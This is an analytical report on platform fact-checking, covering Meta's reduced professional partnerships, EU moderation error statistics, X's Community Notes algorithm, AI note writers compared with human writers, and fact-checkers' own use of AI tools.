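Outside the United States, Meta has renewed fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 but with less money, according to media reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. When the Board asked whether the list of countries with fact-checking partners would stay the same as Community Notes expanded, Meta said it was "subject to change periodically". In the EU, the fact-checking partnership was still running when Meta reported in March 2026, but the company said it would keep its commitments there under review.

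Latin America may be next to lose Meta's professional fact-checking. On 9 September 2026 Meta announced that it had begun testing volunteer notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. It hopes the notes will end the need for professional fact-checking but has given no timeline, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). AFP is one of Meta's partners. Brazil is not part of the test, according to the headline of Correio do Povo's *Sem o Brasil, Meta testa substituto da checagem de fatos*.

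Fact-checking continues in the 16 countries during the test, and users cannot yet see the notes. The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work. Mündges objects that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

### What the European reports reveal about errors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report on their moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Under a separate, voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation, platforms are expected to give more detail on misinformation. The EU has recognised the code under the DSA, and the first reports since then appeared on 24 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

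Governments have little direct part in this work. Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) lists 1,965 orders from national authorities to act against illegal content on Facebook. None is categorised as misinformation, though some of the 483 orders marked "Other" could concern it. Most false claims are legal, so platforms generally deal with them under their own rules.

Meta's clearest figures on errors cover all its rules worldwide. They measure "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

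Meta also reports the 2025 result as a share of all content, saying that less than 0.1% was removed by mistake. Both figures describe the same errors, but the second makes them look much rarer because it divides them by everything people posted. Many people can still be affected. If users post 200 billion items in a quarter and 0.05% are wrongly removed, that is 100 million wrong removals.

Both figures combine decisions made by software and by people, and they cover spam and nudity as well as misinformation. Misinformation makes up a small part of the total, so precision on it could be much lower than the 91% average. Precision also does not measure how much Meta missed.

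The table gives Facebook's figures on appeals in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for the second half of 2025. They combine harmful health misinformation, interference with voting or a census, and inauthentic behaviour such as using fake accounts.

| | Number | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Over 3,400,000 | 100% |
| Removals appealed | Over 3,000 | About 0.1% |
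| Items restored after an appeal | 2,081 | About 0.06% |

Hardly anyone appealed the removals in the last row, and users won about two-thirds of the appeals, so the small number of successful appeals doesn't show that Facebook was almost never wrong. If 10% of these removals were mistaken, roughly the rate Meta gave across all its rules, there were about 340,000 mistakes, and appeals corrected less than 1% of them. The real number may be much lower, since removals of fake account networks could be more accurate than the average removal, and the owners of these networks seldom have grounds to appeal.

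Honest users may also fail to appeal because they miss the notification, don't understand which rule they supposedly broke, expect to lose, or decide that an old post isn't worth the effort. Those who do appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so the success rate of appeals overstates the error rate, while the number of restored items understates the number of errors. YouTube's 2020 figures have the same problem.

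Reversals also depend on how carefully the platform reviews appeals. The median time to handle an appeal was about two minutes in France and four in Germany. Software may have decided many of these appeals, or people may have spent very little time on them. Either could leave some mistakes uncorrected.

The table does not include appeals against fact-checking labels, because users have to make those to the fact-checker. It also excludes misleading posts that Facebook failed to remove, since their authors have nothing to appeal.

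Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its rulings between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Users choose which disputes to bring, and in some cases the Centre found for the user only because the platform had not sent it the content, so this figure isn't an error rate either.

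### Why the figures are hard to compare

Companies define their categories differently, and a single company may use several definitions at once. In its summary of the second half of 2025, Meta said it had removed over 6 million ads for violating its misinformation policy. In the detailed Facebook report, the figure is over 250,000 ads, on Facebook and Instagram combined, for health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour or interference with voting or a census. The first figure is about 24 times the second, so how active Meta looks beside another company could depend heavily on which one is used.

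Some of the figures cannot be right. For Estonia, Meta lists over 2,700 ads removed for those specific reasons but only "over 700" removed for any reason. The German figures have the same problem, with over 23,000 removed for those reasons and over 21,000 for any reason. Another table, meant to show how many items Facebook removed under these policies, is blank because of "technical limitations", although the same report gives that number in its table on appeals.

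Comparisons over time are also difficult. Meta loosened several rules in January 2025, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objects that this changed what counts as a violation. If a platform stops prohibiting a type of post that its software often judged wrongly, the software's precision will rise even though the software is no better. The prevalence of violations may stay low because those posts no longer count.

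The measured rate of violating content also depends on the people who label the samples. Meta attributed most of an apparent rise in nudity, violence and bullying in 2025 to better training and procedures for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If this AI misses the same posts as the AI that removes violations, the measured rate will be too low.

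A half-yearly average can also hide a short failure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period". Meta did not say how many people the bug affected.

Outside tests can fill some of these gaps. For Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), researchers submitted 15 Portuguese-language ads with election disinformation to Facebook before the October election and made sure that none went live. Facebook's review system missed more than half. Because the researchers knew that all 15 ads were false, they could count the false negatives. The sample is very small, though. If Facebook missed 8 of the 15, its true miss rate for such ads could plausibly be between about 30% and 75%. The test also could not measure false positives, because it included no acceptable ads.

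Larger tests would need the platforms' own data. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request it, but the requests submitted in January 2026 had received no response when Science Feedback published its second set of European measurements.

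## Community Notes, where AI writes and people rate

In Community Notes, volunteer contributors reach the verdicts by rating each proposed note, a job Meta's partnership gives to professionals. AI accounts can write notes but cannot rate them, according to a 2025 article in Indicator.

X publishes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm's code, so outsiders can examine this hybrid system in far more detail than Meta's partnership.

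### How the algorithm looks for agreement

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X's algorithm instead estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's views and how much from the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a paper from Harvard University, gives the core formula. In simpler symbols, the predicted rating is m + g + h + (v × w), where:

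- m is a baseline for all ratings
- g is how generous the rater usually is
- h is the note's helpfulness score
- v is the rater's viewpoint and w is the note's.

The algorithm finds the viewpoints that best explain who has agreed with whom. X gives it no data on anyone's politics, but these viewpoints closely match the left-right divide. A note becomes visible if h is at least 0.40, w is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several smaller checks. Its status can change for two weeks, and then X locks it.

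Suppose two people write notes on the flood photograph. For simplicity, let m + g be 0.5 for every rater, and let v be −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. One note gives the photograph's real date and place, and everyone rates it helpful. The best fit is h = 0.5 and w = 0, so the note can appear.

The other note adds a jibe at the city's right-wing mayor. Thirty raters on the left call it helpful and ten on the right call it unhelpful, which is 75% approval, but viewpoint alone explains every rating. With h = 0 and w = −0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. A majority vote would have shown this note, while X's algorithm gives it a helpfulness score of zero.

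Raters can still manipulate the result. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, suppressed helpful notes, and other work in which accounts gamed the algorithm by faking agreement between opposing sides.

### Good notes that run out of ratings

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, as if each note started with about nine ratings of zero. Let s be the average amount by which a note's ratings exceed what the raters' generosity and viewpoints predict. After k ratings, the note's score is roughly s × k / (k + 9). The table shows how many ratings a note needs to reach a score of 0.40.

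| Average surplus (s) | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 9 |

This stops a handful of friends from pushing a note through, but many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every main condition except the score of 0.40. Of these, 33.7% would reach that score if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Most will not get them. Among the older notes in this group, 68.8% received no further ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

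The penalty can also make a favourable rating count against a note. A note needs an average of 0.40, so if a generous rater's "helpful" exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, it lowers the average of a note that has just qualified and can push it back below the threshold.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, and 35,945 others. Raters judged these additional notes about as helpful as those that X had published but the rule did not. Since late 2025, a second model in X's own system has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

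### Admission, quotas and feeds for AI writers

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI writer joins Community Notes. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are assessing their own company's system.

A new AI writer submits practice notes until its latest 50 pass three automatic checks:

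- At least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
- An abuse classifier must accept at least 98% of them.
- A model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether contributors would find a note helpful because it addresses the claim and avoids opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the lowest twentieth.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A link has to open, but the page may not support the note. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 13 never submitted 50 notes and only 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 15 passed but published nothing, and 19 of the remaining 32 were still active in June 2026.

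X limits how many notes each admitted AI writer can submit a day. The limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its rejected ones, as a share of the notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If contributors reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, its limit falls to two a day. Human notes have an average hit rate of 1.4% on a similar measure, which would allow an AI writer about five notes a day.

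AI writers choose posts from four feeds. Posts enter the largest feed after a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true. They move into smaller feeds as more users request a note.

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
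| XL | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

New writers can use only the small feed, which is limited to posts that many people have already questioned, so the base rate is higher for them. To use the XXL feed, a writer needs at least 100 more helpful notes than rejected ones over the previous 90 days.

### From 682,889 posts to 946 helpful notes

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses the same public feeds and faces the same quotas as everyone else's. It handles a post as follows:

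1. A model predicts whether the post will get a helpful note from anyone, based on its content, its author's record and how users are reacting to it.
2. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained on past notes, research the post and write up to three drafts each. Either can decline if the post needs no correction or there are no adequate sources.
3. Other models reject drafts that contributors would probably dislike or that repeat recent mistakes. If the post contains a picture or video, one model compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages.
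4. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail. It can act after only three ratings.

A note on the flood photograph would have to cite a page showing exactly the same picture, because the screenshot check requires proof of where an image came from.

The table follows the posts in the XXL feed over four weeks in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
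|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed the first filter | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| AI drafted a note | 76,787 | 65.8% |
| AI submitted a note | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Note became helpful | 946 | 10.5% |

About one post in 722 got a helpful note from the Community Writer. One user's doubt is enough to put a post in this feed, so many of the other posts were presumably accurate, and the figure doesn't show how many misleading posts the writer missed.

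Miller and colleagues give a partial measure of what the first filter loses. Before filtering, the feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a helpful note, and afterwards it included 55.8%. The filter removed 83% of all posts, including about a quarter of those on which a helpful note was clearly possible. Some of that quarter probably had few views. The model learns to skip such posts because a note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed, and a post with few views is unlikely to attract that many.

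The Community Writer discards 88% of the drafts just before submission, the largest cut at any stage. Quotas encourage this caution because a failed note lowers the hit rate even if the software deletes it.

### Comparing AI notes with human notes

In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, but used only 22% of contributors' ratings. It produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. It chooses promising posts and deletes weak notes before many people spend time rating them.

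The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers an earlier period, from September 2025 to March 2026, and compares 31,464 AI notes with about 392,000 human ones. It found that 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes reached helpful status. AI writers needed 304 ratings for each helpful note, compared with 908 for people. R Street, an American think tank, uses the results to argue against European-style regulation of platforms.

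Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers select posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything, including posts that few contributors will see. Also, 17.6% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. If none of those notes were rated helpful, about 10.8% of the other human notes were.

Li and Bakker, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have co-written an earlier paper with members of X's Community Notes team. From November 2025 to January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

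In their study, 18.02% of the human notes reached "helpful" status, about twice the rate R Street found for human notes in general. People evidently do much better on the kinds of posts that AI writers choose, so R Street's figures are weak evidence that AI writes better notes.

The AI notes in this study had a lower success rate, 13.07%, which Li and Bakker attribute mainly to timing. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes receive more ratings, and the human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. A note with an average surplus of 0.55 scores 0.47 after 51 ratings and becomes visible, but with only 22 ratings it would score 0.39 and stay hidden.

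The AI writer also covered posts that drew less attention. About half its notes were on posts where no person had written one. In Li and Bakker's data, notes on those posts averaged about 17 ratings, compared with 44 for notes on posts that had both AI and human notes.

The table shows how the comparison changes when Li and Bakker allow for these differences or look at individual ratings.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
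|---|---|---|
| Became helpful, all notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Became helpful, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Became helpful, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Average score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

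Individual raters liked the AI notes better, especially raters near the centre. Li and Bakker's fitted equation implies that this advantage disappears among raters far enough to the right (a viewpoint of about 0.55) and at the extreme left (about −1). When they paired the notes on each post and gave every post equal weight, the AI note had the higher score 46.4% of the time, which is not clearly different from half. The AI notes seem slightly more popular with raters, but they probably would not appear much more often than human notes submitted at the same time.

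Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. Among ratings that were not fully favourable, raters chose the "not needed" tag in 36.6% of those for AI notes and 25.7% of those for human notes on the same posts. The AI writer often took jokes, satire and opinions too literally. The R Street Institute found the same weakness and estimated that contributors spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

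R Street also values the AI notes at $577,000 to about $3.4 million in professional labour. Those figures assume 20 minutes to 2 hours of work for every note written, including the 82% that had not reached helpful status. Counting only the helpful notes would give about $104,000 to $625,000.

R Street's projection of unused potential looks optimistic for a similar reason. It estimates that 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would yield 6,193 helpful notes if contributors reviewed them all, because 88.8% of the AI notes that got a final verdict were judged helpful. But contributors can ignore notes they don't find useful, so the unreviewed notes may be worse than the reviewed ones, which is the selective labels problem again. A writer can also raise the share of its notes judged helpful by deleting weak ones before contributors reject them.

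### Who writes first

Li and Bakker found that AI notes usually came after human ones. But Miller and colleagues found that, excluding deleted notes, the Community Writer submitted the first note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Li and Bakker's AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, while the Community Writer could use the XXL feed, where 10% of posts arrive within nine minutes. The other writers in the 60% figure include rival AI accounts, so the Community Writer's lead over people alone may be different.

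Faster AI writing can shorten only the delay before a note is submitted, because contributors still have to rate it. In Li and Bakker's sample, AI notes that were rated helpful took a median of 7.4 hours after submission to reach that status, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. R Street found almost no difference in the time to a verdict, which was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes.

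### Letting people improve the AI's draft

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note after an experienced contributor flags a post. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok can then write a new version. In Supernotes, by contrast, people write the drafts and AI merges them.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. They found that notes generally improved with revision, and that suggestions challenging the draft's main claim were among the most helpful. Two of the researchers developed Supernotes with a member of X's team.

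However, only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. X treats each version as a new note, so one post can count as several failures. The low rate also reflects a shortage of ratings. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of those who rated the first version also rated the second, so a better draft needed mostly new raters.

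Collaborative notes reach posts that other writers overlook. On 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from earlier ratings over to each new version of a note.

### Helpful notes and true notes

The algorithm measures whether people who usually disagree approve of a note. Their agreement is useful evidence of accuracy, because one side will usually object to a partisan falsehood. But both sides can make the same mistake, and one side can reject a true note. The R Street Institute describes a further filter that holds back notes with sharply divided ratings, even if most raters approved of them.

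The best direct evidence of accuracy comes from notes on COVID-19 vaccines. A team led by the University of California at San Diego checked a random sample of 205 of them, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. Miller and colleagues report that the team found 97% of the notes entirely accurate. The notes date from the year after December 2022, before X admitted AI writers, and medical evidence on vaccines is much clearer than evidence on many political claims.

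None of the three studies comparing AI notes with human notes had experts check whether the notes were true. Li and Bakker's data offer some indirect evidence. Among ratings that were not fully favourable, raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI writer also cited sites with slightly better ratings for factual reporting, although only 58% of its links and 38% of the human writers' links went to rated sites.

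The Community Writer's models learn from contributors' past ratings which posts to choose, which drafts to submit and which notes to delete. This should make its notes more acceptable to both sides, but it will make them more accurate only to the extent that contributors notice errors in fluent writing.

A false note can do harm before contributors have finished rating it. Columbia Journalism Review describes one such note about a protest video. The note spread as a screenshot and led people to publicly accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation.

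Notes also depend on professional fact-checkers. Miller and colleagues cite work by Borenstein and colleagues showing that notes on already documented misinformation are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. AI writers seem to rely on them more than people do. In Li and Bakker's study, 3.9% of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes, and 7.7% cited the news agency Reuters, compared with 1.6%. If notes replaced professional fact-checkers, AI writers would lose some of their best evidence.

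### Effects on reposting

X does not attach notes at random, so researchers have to estimate how a post would have spread without one. Miller and colleagues cite two such studies. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that they fell by 62% on average and that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled.

These percentages apply only to what happens after a note appears, and notes often appear late. Laprevotte cites earlier research in which notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place. Cutting the remaining 20% by 62% would reduce total engagement by only about 12%. According to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), the published version of the Chuai study estimates a similar reduction in total engagement across the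 system, 14.9%. Notes had less effect on political posts and on posts from high-profile accounts.

The data end in June 2024, before AI began writing notes. Notes that appear sooner should prevent more of the spread, but to show how much difference AI makes, a study would have to compare how often people repost posts with AI-written notes and posts with human-written ones.

### False posts without notes

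Community Notes can't correct false posts that never get a note, and in October 2026 NewsGuard reported that X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings and data on false claims, so it may benefit from evidence that volunteers miss many of them.

The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report, says that 13 of "dozens" of posts had notes but does not give the total. If those 13 posts were 6.9% of the sample, it contained 188 or 189 posts. NewsGuard was tracking only 27 claims, so the percentage seems to refer to posts, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes it, rather than to separate claims. IBTimes UK also reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 claims (85%) had no notes.

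With 13 notes on about 188 posts, the normal margin of error would put coverage at roughly 4% to 12%. The uncertainty is greater than that because many posts repeated the same few claims. NewsGuard also chose falsehoods about a divisive subject, on which contributors are especially unlikely to agree. Its figure is a reasonable basis for concern about viral election claims, but it is a poor estimate of coverage across all misleading posts.

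Other counts of posts on X found low coverage too, although each selected posts differently.

| Posts on X | With a visible note | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 188 posts with false claims about the 2026 midterms | 7% | NewsGuard |
| Posts that fact-checkers in Europe had reviewed, 2024 | 12%, including other warning labels | Science Feedback |
| Posts checked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 | 20.5% | Mantzarlis |
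| 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections | 26% | Center for Countering Digital Hate |

The second row comes from Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed*, and the last from an audit by a campaign group that X has sued, reported by Fortune (2024). Professional fact-checkers or their allies produced most of these figures, and they chose posts that professionals considered important. Contributors may have added notes to many other misleading posts that the counts leave out.

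Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, responded to the 2024 audit by pointing to the notes that did appear. Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job* quotes him as saying that in one month hundreds of such notes had appeared on thousands of posts and received tens of millions of views. These figures show that the system was active, but not what share of misleading posts it reached. X did not respond to AFP's questions about the 2026 figure.

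Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who wrote shortly before the midterms that notes still failed to address most election falsehoods despite the addition of AI. The rating process may be one reason, since more drafts can't help if raters on one side refuse to approve any correction. In R Street's data, AI notes on politics reached "helpful" status 15.8% of the time, more often than human ones (5.7%) but less often than AI notes in general.

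### Meta's notes

Meta based its system on X's published algorithm but keeps its version secret. Meta publishes 6% of proposed notes, according to a figure Laprevotte cites.

Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of AFP-checked posts on Instagram, about a seventh of the share he found on X. He was the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network, which worked with Meta on its professional fact-checking programme.

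He also collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026), he reports that about a quarter concerned US politics. Many notes added opinions or unnecessary context rather than checking facts. Some corrected politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional partners to do.

Meta publishes only about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours, while its spokesperson says about 240 appear each day. Mantzarlis found the rest through a data feed behind the public page. Nobody outside Meta can repeat Li and Bakker's analysis on its platforms, because outsiders lack the rejected notes and the individual ratings.

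### Who controls the notes

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X, according to Indicator. Human writing had been much less concentrated. In 2024, when more than 30,000 people were writing notes each month, the most productive 7.5% of authors wrote half of the helpful notes.

Indicator says that this power has passed to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street also credits small operators with the best AI notes, although it says in the same report that it cannot tell who runs the accounts. But Miller and colleagues report that X's own writer was producing more than half of the helpful notes by June. The power is therefore concentrated mainly in X, which also runs the feeds, the quotas and the rating algorithm.

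X replies that people still decide. Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them. Miller and colleagues stress that although AI changes how notes are written, contributors alone decide which ones appear. This is a strong answer to the fear that X could publish whatever its model wrote, because neither X nor an outside operator can make a note visible without approval from raters on both sides.

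Contributors can approve only the notes they see. If Grok classifies a false post as accurate, the Community Writer will not propose a note. Other AI writers may make the same mistake, because models often share errors and some writers, including Li and Bakker's, use Grok for research. A person can still write the missing note, and 30% of posts with a helpful note in June had no AI note.

It is uncertain whether enough people will keep writing notes. On another 42% of the posts with helpful notes, no person had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues infer from this that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but some may not have seen the post, and others may have stopped writing. R Street found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable until March 2026. However, Indicator reported in 2025 that the number of active authors was falling, and that people were about 5% more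 likely to write again if X published their first note. AI notes could weaken that incentive by taking up raters' time, although the Community Writer's modest use of ratings reduces this risk.

The R Street Institute proposes that AI accounts should also rate notes, with their ratings counting less than people's. That would ease the shortage of ratings but undermine X's strongest reply to its critics, which is that people make the final decision.

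## What fact-checkers report from their own work

Professional fact-checkers use AI too, but mostly to find and prepare material that a person then judges. The broadest figures come from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey that 141 organisations in 71 countries answered in February 2026. These organisations make up about 78% of the signatories to the network's code of principles.

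### The steps they hand over

Only 5.1% of the organisations said they did not use AI, down from 20% a year earlier. The table shows the most common uses.

| Use of AI | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Research or gathering information | 77.4% |
| Translation | 55.5% |
| Producing images, video or audio | 37.2% |
| Writing or editing | 30.7% |

These figures probably overstate routine use. Only 53.3% of organisations had made AI tools part of their workflow, so about a quarter must have reported research uses that were still occasional or experimental.

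For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers between May and September 2025, from organisations working in 41 countries. The fact-checkers used AI to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and find earlier checks. According to the companion paper, *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), some only put questions to a chatbot, while others had built their own systems or even chatbots that check claims for the public. The study included only fact-checkers who used generative AI at work, and all the interviews were in English.

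Some organisations also use AI after publication, for example to send a correction to people who saw the original claim. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, describes a project that compared interviews with the written rules of 18 fact-checking organisations. The two were largely consistent. Human responsibility was a firm requirement in both, and the rules often banned producing content automatically.

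### Why people keep the verdict

The fact-checkers in the Bozkurt study had seen AI invent sources and write fluent but misleading text. They also worried about AI's grasp of local context. One, who works in several parts of Africa, said that platforms' AI is programmed in one part of the world but used everywhere. Someone who commutes through the station named in the flood photograph's caption might see at once that the picture shows a different building, while a model might have to find another photograph to compare. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 36.5% of organisations named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle to using AI.

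Some AI output is also hard to publish because it does little to help readers judge whether a picture is real. Fengler reports that fact-checkers consider detectors of AI-generated content unreliable and struggle to explain a result such as "60–70% AI-generated".

A wrong verdict can harm a fact-checker more than it harms a platform. In *From Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, respondents said that one misleading check among thousands of correct ones could damage their reputation. German media organisations also have a duty to trace and justify their conclusions. In the earlier example, where a wrong label was 10 times as bad as a review, software could act alone if it was more than 90% sure. If a wrong verdict is 100 times as bad as a review, the software has to be more than 99% sure.

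Even writing is hard to automate completely. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes QRAFT, a system that drafts whole fact-checking articles. Experts said a complete draft did not save them much time, because they had to check every argument against the evidence. It did give them ideas for structuring their own article, but they would prefer to guide the software at each stage. The experiments described earlier found that combining people and AI worked better for creating content than for making decisions, but a draft fact-check contains dozens of small factual decisions that somebody has to verify.

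### Full Fact's tools

Full Fact has built its software around the steps before the verdict. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) and the charity's own description of the tools set out the process:

1. The software collects text from news sites, social media and parliamentary records, and transcribes broadcasts, podcasts and videos. On a typical weekday it processes about a third of a million sentences.
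2. It labels the type of claim in each sentence and drops those that fact-checkers seldom want, such as predictions, which nobody can verify yet. This leaves tens of thousands.
3. It sorts the claims by topic and scores how much each one deserves a check.
4. It compares new sentences with claims Full Fact has already checked and sends an alert when someone repeats one.
5. A fact-checker chooses a claim, researches it, gives the person who made it a chance to reply where appropriate, and writes the article. Colleagues then review and edit it.

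Matching claims was harder than Full Fact expected. Its first method compared the meanings of sentences but often matched claims about different people or places. For example, it might have paired a claim about unemployment in Leeds with one about Leicester. The developers added software that recognises names and trained a model to predict whether two sentences matched. They have since added a generative model, which needs fewer examples and is therefore easier to adapt to other languages.

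The tools can also estimate how much harm a claim might do. Nyariki (2025) explains in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* that the estimate depends on how wrong the claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. A false cure for a serious illness would therefore rank above a silly story about a celebrity, even if both were equally false.

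In February 2025 Full Fact said it never asked a model whether a claim was true, because no model could reliably answer. Grok-3's results on posts from X suggest that this reason has become weaker. But a model still can't phone a railway operator unless someone gives it the means, and it can't take responsibility for the published verdict.

The best evidence that the tools save time comes from Arabic-speaking fact-checkers. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports a survey of 15 organisations before and after they used the tools. Thirteen said the tools had significantly sped up their work. Twelve said they could now check speeches live, including seven that could not do so before. Before using the tools, only one organisation typically spent less than an hour a day on media monitoring, whereas eight could extract claims in under an hour with them.

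The last two figures describe slightly different tasks, so they don't show exactly how much time the organisations saved. At least ten other organisations in the pilot did not complete both surveys, and they may have found the tools less useful. Full Fact also sells licences for the software. The tools supported more than 145 published checks over four months. If all 25 or so organisations were using them, that is only about one or two checks a month each, so finding claims faster evidently left most of the work still to do.

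### Less money and fewer staff

The Arab organisations lost the tools in 2025, after Google stopped funding Full Fact's work. The head of their partner organisation said specialists had gone back to labour-intensive manual methods. A fact-checking desk that relies on another organisation's software can lose much of its capacity when a funder it has no contract with withdraws support.

Full Fact received more than £1 million from Google in 2024, directly or through funds the company supports, out of a total income of £2.9 million. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the charity cut 11 posts at the end of 2025, about a quarter of its staff, and is probably producing fewer checks than a year earlier. It still owns and develops its tools. According to Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter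 of what the charity checks.

Other organisations are under similar pressure. The table compares the last two years in the International Fact-Checking Network's surveys.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |

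Only 22.6% of organisations described their finances as sustainable, and 45.3% said their revenue had fallen. These figures may understate the financial problems, because organisations that have closed don't answer surveys. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) cites a census by the Duke Reporters' Lab, which found that three times as many fact-checking outlets closed in 2025 as opened.

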